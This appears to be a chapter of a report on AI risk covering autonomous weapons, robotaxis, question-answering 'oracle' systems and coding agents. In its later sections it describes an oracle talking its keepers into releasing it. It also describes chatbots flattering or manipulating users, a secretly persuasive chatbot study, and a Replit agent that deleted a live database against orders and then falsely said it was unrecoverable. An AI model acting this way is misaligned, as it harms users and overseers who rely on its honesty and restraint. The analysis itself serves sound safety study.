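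In a small example from Iraq on 24 March 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 from its own side. The pilot mistook the signal for that of an enemy missile site and fired at the radar, but nobody was hurt. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND Corporation report by Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One wargame is weak evidence about real wars, but it is easy to believe that speed could cause unintended escalation there too.

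If an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, it may be hard to hold any individual responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). The commander did not choose the victims and may have been unable to foresee the attack. The programmers wrote the software years earlier for other circumstances. Punishing the machine makes no sense. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a prosecutor could fail to convict anyone involved.

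Those who think existing law is adequate reply that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and that a commander who activates a weapon without understanding its likely effects has already done wrong. This argument works well for compensation between states and for recklessness, but less well when a commander carefully uses a weapon that passed its tests and it still kills civilians. The same gap exists for ordinary weapons that malfunction, but autonomy widens it by moving more of the decision from the commander to people far from the battlefield.

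### The US directive

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or prompt them for instructions. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's display and switch its functions on and off.

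Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops use them. The officials check the design, the testing, the legal review and the risk to people and things that are not targets. A weapon whose algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially needs new approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A legislative provision in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

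The review has large exemptions. It does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, provided they target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles would probably be exempt, although a Patriot killed the crew of the Tornado after misidentifying their aircraft as a missile. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests, but the three officials need not review them. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible Pentagon office, told reporters in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon. Breaking Defense also reported that as of 2019, seven years after the first version, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review.

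On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where "controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system.

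Critics expect the revision to weaken the safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that a Pentagon memo on AI in January apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for review and verification into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill also included draft rules, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described passage of the Senate's rules as uncertain.

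Rules also need people to apply them. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

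### The UN talks and the case for a treaty

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

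The CCW's review conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that in the last days most states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, the "protocol" became "an instrument". In the early hours of 21 November, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate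 on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to US and Russian opposition.

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether each new weapon would be lawful.

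People who favour relying on the existing laws of war argue that these laws already forbid what people fear most, since it is illegal to use a weapon among civilians if it cannot tell them from soldiers. They add that autonomous weapons might eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, and that a broad ban would outlaw defences against missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

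Supporters of a treaty answer that humanitarian law specifies what an attack must achieve but barely addresses how much control a person must have. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, which a commander who activates a weapon hours earlier cannot know. Some also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Cheap weapons that need no operators could also let a small group attack large numbers of people, and better accuracy would increase this danger of misuse.

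The two sides disagree less about missile defence than the word "ban" suggests. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and limiting the rest by target, place, duration and scale. These rules would permit a supervised Patriot battery. The proposal seems better than a complete ban because it lets states keep the defensive weapons they are least likely to give up. Verification would still be difficult. Supporters can point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW and which reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But mines had limited military value for most of the countries that gave them up, and autonomous drones may be more useful to them.

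### Waymo's record

Driverless cars go through similar steps to autonomous weapons. Sensors detect objects, software classifies them and predicts their movements, and the car steers or brakes. Passengers cannot take over. Remote staff can respond to a car's requests for guidance, but they do not normally drive it.

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, 2026). Kusano and colleagues explained the method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported to the federal government by the miles its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. For the human rate, they used police records from the same cities, adjusted to match the areas where Waymo drives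 and to include injury crashes not reported to the police.

That last adjustment makes the human record look worse, but it is too small to explain the gap. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the adjustment raises the human rate by half. Without it, an 82 per cent reduction would be 73 per cent. The analysis also includes crashes that other drivers caused, so Waymo's lower rate does not come from leaving those out.

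The comparison with human drivers has more serious limits. Waymo's staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check much of the crash data. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four in this distance. The 2025 paper covered only ordinary streets, so its results do not apply to freeways.

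Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo also issued two safety recalls that month, one without a fix at the time, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

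Driverless cars that run the same software can make the same mistake. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a second Waymo car hit the same truck a few minutes later. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely make the same one in quick succession. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average safety record and still risk many failures at once, for instance after a faulty update, and that risk would not show up in the average until the failures had happened.

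### Permits, recalls and reports

In the United States, states decide who may drive on their roads, and the federal government regulates the vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Each permit specifies the conditions in which the cars may drive, such as types of road, speeds and weather, so the state can ban a company's cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers.

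The department can also stop a fleet completely. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, but here it caused further injury. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging.

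Federal law does not require approval before a new car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, most of which cover equipment such as brakes and lights rather than the quality of the driving. A company that later finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and fix it free of charge. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. For a driverless car, the fix is often a software update, which can reach the whole fleet within days. If no fix exists, the company can keep the cars away from the conditions that cause the problem.

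NHTSA learns about many defects through a standing order from 2021, which it relaxed in 2025. Companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving within days and many lesser ones monthly. The order covers only crashes, so a car driving into an empty construction zone might never appear in the reports. A California law has begun to fill that gap. Since July 2026, it has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

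### Same profile, different risk

Waymo's record mostly supports the claim in the *Singapore Consensus* that driverless cars pose little risk of loss of control. Waymo's cars did not immediately obey the highway patrol, but the state and the company took all of them off the freeways within days, and the cars did nothing to prevent it. The Patriot record does not contradict the claim either, since crews could switch the batteries off. The crew in Kuwait had no reason to doubt the software in the minute available to them.

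The two systems share a profile but differ greatly in their risks of accidents and misuse. Unlike a car, a weapon does harm even when it works perfectly, so its safety depends on who chose the target and why. A car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually slow down or stop, though Cruise's case shows that this can go wrong. An air-defence battery that can't identify an incoming object has no equally safe option, because holding fire may let a real missile through. The Department of Defense accepts this in its directive, where minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk".

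Weapons also face an enemy who is trying to make them fail. The directive lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the causes of failure. Few road users study a driverless car's software for weaknesses, so a good record over 270 million miles is decent evidence about the next million on similar roads. A weapon's record is weaker evidence, because the enemy learns from each encounter and changes tactics. It is also much shorter, since real attacks are rare. Patriot's operators had nine ballistic missiles to learn from in 2003, while Waymo's cars now complete about nine rides every ten seconds.

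## What can go wrong with a capable general system that only answers questions?

An oracle only produces text, so it cannot place a trade or fire a missile. Somebody has to read the text before anything else happens, which rules out accidents like Knight Capital's, in which software did its damage before anyone could diagnose the fault. But an answer can still do harm through the person who reads it. Some users want answers for bad purposes, and some answers change what people believe or how they feel. A published forecast can also cause the event it predicts.

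### From boxed oracles to Scientist AI

According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways to control an oracle, including physical isolation and limits on what people may ask it. One worry was that an oracle might talk its keepers into releasing it. They concluded that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

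In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles, which only answer questions, with "genies", which carry out one command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended goals. An oracle's advantage is that people can read the answer before anyone acts on it. He saw two main dangers. Whoever owned a very capable oracle would gain great power over everyone else, and an oracle that searched hard for the best answer might find a harmful way to get it, such as seizing more computers for the calculation. The second danger arises only if the system has something like a goal and some way to act on it.

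Modern chatbots may have something like goals. Developers first train them to imitate human text and then reward the answers that people rate highly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that both steps can produce goals that nobody specified, such as pleasing the user. In their view, dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Aguirre makes the same argument about autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chatbot without tools has little autonomy by his definition, but it could still have goals and pursue them through its answers.

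Bengio and colleagues' alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals and almost no ways to act on the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Theories get more weight if they are short and predict the data well. Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. The researchers expect this to penalise theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra bits.

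Keeping several theories at once helps the system answer questions about danger. Suppose it gives 90 per cent weight to a theory that puts the chance of a new chemical process exploding at 1 per cent, and 10 per cent weight to a theory that puts it at 60 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the system used only the theory with the most weight.

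To keep the system from acquiring goals, the developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer. They would also relabel most of the text, so that a web page asserting X would enter the data as "this author wrote X". The system would estimate separately whether X is true. In principle, it could then learn that people flatter and lie without learning to do the same.

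A Scientist AI could also check the actions of other AI systems. If a company's agent proposed to delete some old files, the checker would consider each plausible reading of the company's safety rules, estimate the probability that the deletion would break at least one rule, and block it if that probability exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, this guardrail would stop the chemical process above, although a check based only on the best single theory would have allowed it. Bengio and colleagues add that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, since a more capable agent might find harmful actions that look safe to the checker.

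In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal safety case for the part of the system that makes predictions. Its central result is a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors can be sorted into groups with about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not measure *R* or *C* in a real network.

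The argument for a tiny *R* is that a catastrophe would require many false reassurances that are consistent with each other, which few predictors would produce by chance. If each of 20 safety checks failed independently one time in ten, all 20 would fail together once in 10²⁰ attempts. The assumption of independence is probably the weakest point in the argument, because errors in neural networks often have a common cause, and one blind spot could make all 20 checks fail.

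The work comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero acknowledges that the safety case rests on assumptions and does not cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The safety case specifies what the relabelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In one experiment described by LawZero, researchers tampered with existing language models' internal activity on one sentence, and the models could tell which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. This may help to show whether a model can detect that it is being trained, but it does not test Scientist AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate aim as a guardrail for other companies' models.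 According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026), so funding is less of an obstacle than it was.

### Misuse

A malicious user can carry out a harmful plan themselves and needs the AI only for expertise. Researchers call the difference AI makes to such a person "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

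The evidence on uplift is mixed. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted ordinary biology laboratory work. Access to that year's language models did not significantly raise the share who completed the core tasks, although the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual steps. Hands-on skill seems hard to learn from text. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Models have improved greatly since the trial, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

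An oracle without goals can still be misused, because a malicious user wants honest and accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use a Scientist AI to design weapons or tailor propaganda, or could connect it to software that carries out its suggestions. They propose using a second copy of the system to screen each question and answer and block the dangerous ones.

Screening works best when a single exchange reveals the danger. A patient user can split a dangerous project into many questions that each look harmless. This is harder to catch because a Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, which is meant to stop it from forming long-term plans. The software around it would have to monitor users by keeping records and looking for patterns.

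### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether leading AI models are more persuasive than skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that chatted about something non-political.

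| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

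The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work by Hackenburg in which the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring the message to the reader, though other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring. More factual content does not guarantee accuracy, since in that earlier work, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

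*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, so they were sure to see the message. An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), points out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most people never choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about public policy.

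A company could try to get around this by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they randomly assigned some users to spend eight weeks with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. At the end, some users of the normal chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

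The covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions formed a bell curve around an even split, the campaign would move about 1.4 per cent of people from one side to the other, and the conversation about 14 per cent.

This limits what the laboratory results imply about secret influence. The subject was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the gap. The covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment and then argue gently enough to go unnoticed, which probably kept it from sending the long, fact-filled replies that work best. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke consumer backlash.

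The study is only partly reassuring, because it covered one subject on which few people hold strong views. A shift of 1.4 per cent could also decide a close referendum, if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produced it on a question people were about to vote on. However, the survey measured the open conversation's effect almost immediately, and some of it may have faded later.

The covert result is least reassuring when an official asks an oracle directly which policy to choose. The official raises the subject, reads the whole answer and expects it to contain an argument, so a slanted answer would look like ordinary help. This is also where an oracle could most plausibly contribute to a loss of control, if it had goals of its own or its owner had given it some.

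### Flattery and dependence

Chatbots can also harm their users when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. If developers reward a model for answers that users like, it may learn to agree with users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably contributed to the flattery.

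*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also had participants discuss a real quarrel with either a flattering or a more neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that made its chatbot more honest might lose customers.

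Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, can manipulate users into staying. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In follow-up experiments, these tactics kept people talking for longer, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

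The gravest cases involve suicide. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, took his own life. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. Individual cases do not show how common such harm is. Be Giant cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show possible signs of serious self-harm. That would be a little over one in a thousand of its users at the time. About 5 per cent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so the figure probably reflects how many vulnerable people use chatbots more than how many the chatbots have harmed.

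Training a predictor like Scientist AI would not reward flattery, because it would not be based on users' approval. People might still come to depend on the system because its answers were good. Intelligence in Aguirre's sense seems to matter little for this type of harm. The characters the Florida boy talked to ran on a model well below human expert level. Like Knight's router, they had only one of the three properties, which in their case was generality.

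### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even an honest oracle affects the world if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank holds £100 million in deposits and can pay out £30 million of that at short notice. An oracle that everyone trusts publishes the probability that the bank will fail this month.

If the forecast is below 20 per cent, most customers stay calm and withdraw a total of £10 million. The bank can pay this, and has only a 5 per cent chance of failing for some other reason. If the forecast is 20 per cent or more, customers try to withdraw £50 million. The bank then fails unless the central bank steps in, which happens one time in ten, so the chance of failure is 90 per cent.

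| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Does the forecast match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | No |
| 50% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

Two forecasts are correct, and the choice between them largely decides whether the bank survives. Accuracy alone does not settle which one to publish.

Rewarding the oracle for accuracy can make matters worse. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The 5 per cent forecast has an average error of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and the 90 per cent forecast has an average error of 0.09, so the 5 per cent forecast scores better. But if the central bank steps in only one time in a hundred, the second correct forecast becomes 99 per cent, and its average error falls to 0.0099. An oracle trained on this measure would then score best by causing the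 bank run, because the bank's failure would be nearly certain and therefore easier to predict.

Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the 2012 paper, proposed removing this incentive with a counterfactual oracle, which he and Xavier O'Rorke described in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Each time the oracle answers, a random device determines whether the answer is hidden from everyone. If it is hidden, the operators later score it against the outcome. If people can read the answer, it isn't scored. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For this bank, customers who saw no forecast would presumably stay calm, so the answer would be 5 per cent.

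Under this safeguard, if the device hides one answer in a hundred, the operators must ask about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. If a hidden answer contains a warning, nobody receives it. The method also works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

It does not make publication safe either. Suppose the bank has a 25 per cent chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle correctly answers 25 per cent, which is high enough to make customers panic, and the chance of failure jumps to 90 per cent. The answer causes a run even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one.

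Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if its answer were deleted at once. Nobody then has to hide real answers, but the system must reason correctly about a situation that may not appear in its data. A second copy of the system would judge whether releasing the answer could do harm. It would presumably withhold the 25 per cent forecast, although customers who knew how the system worked might take a missing forecast as a bad sign.

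In Bengio and colleagues' safety case, ordinary software chooses between the two correct forecasts by following explicit rules that people can audit. It would probably publish the 5 per cent forecast. That is sensible, but it is a decision about what should happen to the bank, and someone needs the authority to make it.

Sometimes no forecast is correct. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of failure is 20 per cent or more. A rescue cuts the actual chance to 2 per cent, and without one it is 40 per cent. Any forecast below 20 per cent is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. The safety case suggests publishing the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 20 per cent. That forecast is 18 points too high, but it leads the regulator to rescue the bank.

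### Answers that nobody can check

Some answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. For example, anyone can confirm that two large primes are the factors of a larger number by multiplying them. Other answers can be checked by waiting, like a forecast of next week's weather. Answers are difficult when people can neither check nor safely test them, such as whether a new AI system has hidden goals or whether a drug will cause harm in 30 years.

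If an oracle makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen checkable questions, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar questions is below 0.3 per cent. That estimate may not hold for questions that nobody can check, because they differ by definition from those in the test.

Paul Christiano and colleagues described a particularly difficult version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). If people train a model by rewarding answers that look right to them, it could learn to report either what it has worked out about the world or what a human judge would believe. Both kinds of answer earn the same reward whenever the judge is right. They differ when the judge is fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most.

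A Scientist AI partly addresses this problem by separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so people can ask it about the facts instead of about human opinion. It must also state the reasoning behind an answer and give each step a probability, which makes a false conclusion harder to hide. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains open for knowledge the system cannot put into words.

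Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that operators could build several oracles from different code and data, and show people an answer only if all the oracles agreed. This would catch errors that only one oracle makes, but it would do less about errors they share. Today's leading models may share many errors because they learn from much of the same text.

### Rules for systems that only talk

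Access controls are the main defence against misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who try to get around these safeguards. These measures work only while the developer runs the model. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues for strong restrictions on releasing powerful models to the public, because people who download a model can usually remove its safeguards. Open models also benefit research and competition, and such restrictions would reduce those benefits.

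Limiting an oracle's output can reduce its ability to manipulate people. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed making an oracle choose from a short list of answers that people had written in advance. A choice among eight options conveys only three bits of information, too little for a persuasive speech. Most uses of a chatbot also require longer answers, so this limit suits a few high-stakes uses.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required that people be told when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Disclosure protects people from impersonation but may do little about persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

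Laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the companion is not human. New York requires a reminder of this every three hours in a long conversation. California requires the same reminder for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. It also lets people who are harmed sue. China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025, which called for a reminder after two hours and for a human to take over the conversation if a user mentioned suicide.

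These laws deal with emergencies and with confusion about what the user is talking to. They do much less about a chatbot that agrees with everything. Aguirre proposes giving AI assistants a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that makes lawyers put their clients' interests before their own. This seems a good fit, since users, like lawyers' clients, generally can't check the advice they get. A court would still have to decide when reassurance becomes flattery, and a user who enjoyed the flattery might never complain.

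A shutdown switch does little against most of these harms. Trading firms must have one because it works well on a machine that is still acting, but by the time anyone knows that an oracle's answer was harmful, the user already has it. Switching the oracle off won't retrieve copied instructions or bring deposits back to a bank. It can prevent the next harmful answer, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, but only if the developer has noticed the problem and still controls every copy of the model.

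Users may also object to a shutdown. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some describing the model as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

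## What goes wrong with general agents that are not very competent?

Weak general agents attempt almost any computer task, such as answering email or writing software, and often fail. Unlike an oracle, they can act on their mistakes immediately. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In early 2026 thousands of people connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to their email and files with few safeguards. An agent needs very little skill to cause an accident, though most known accidents have been small.

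### A model in a loop

A scaffold turns a language model into an agent. It sends the model a goal, a list of tools and any notes from earlier work. The model outputs the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

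*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail OpenClaw, a free scaffold of this kind. The owner chooses a model and connects it to chat apps, email and other services. The agent's operating instructions and long-term memory are ordinary text files, all of which it can edit. Every 30 minutes, the scaffold prompts the model to work through a checklist. An agent running on a personal computer can by default access every file, password and service. Owners accept this partly because they can't predict what a general agent will need for its next task.

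A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds compress long histories into summaries. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The survey cites a 2026 report of an agent that, after this kind of loss, took destructive actions against the user's explicit instructions, although nobody had attacked it.

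### How errors add up

Aguirre's example of a 20-step plan follows a general rule. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. At 98 per cent per step, the chance is about 36 per cent for 50 steps and 13 per cent for 100.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. An agent may also notice a mistake and fix it, as coding agents often do when a test fails. If it fixes three in every four mistakes, the share of steps left with an error falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13 to 61 per cent.

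Mistakes also cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on the easier half of its tasks and gets 96 per cent of steps right on the difficult half. Its average is still 98 per cent, but it now completes 56 per cent of 50-step tasks, compared with 36 per cent if it were 98 per cent accurate on every task. It completes only 13 per cent of the difficult ones, which would surprise an owner who had tried it only on easy tasks.

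One mistake can also cause others, because the model treats its earlier output as fact. This doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, but it makes the imperfect ones worse. Vanlightly mentions a case from July 2025 in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted a user's files. According to the user's analysis, the agent tried to create a folder and did not notice that the command had failed. It then moved his files to the missing folder one after another, and each overwrote the last.

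Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*, and 19 of them raised inaccuracy as a concern because errors compound over many turns. One developer considered an agent harmful to the system it worked on if the agent's performance fell below 80 per cent. If that meant 80 per cent per step, an agent at that threshold would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 11 per cent of the time.

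### The deleted database

The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, which published its own account of the incident. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs software from plain-English requests. He had ordered a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

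The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. The AI Incident Database, however, still lists the case as a loss of production data. Some of the story comes from the agent's answers when Lemkin questioned it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Those answers are weak evidence of why it deleted anything, since it was wrong about whether the data could be restored.

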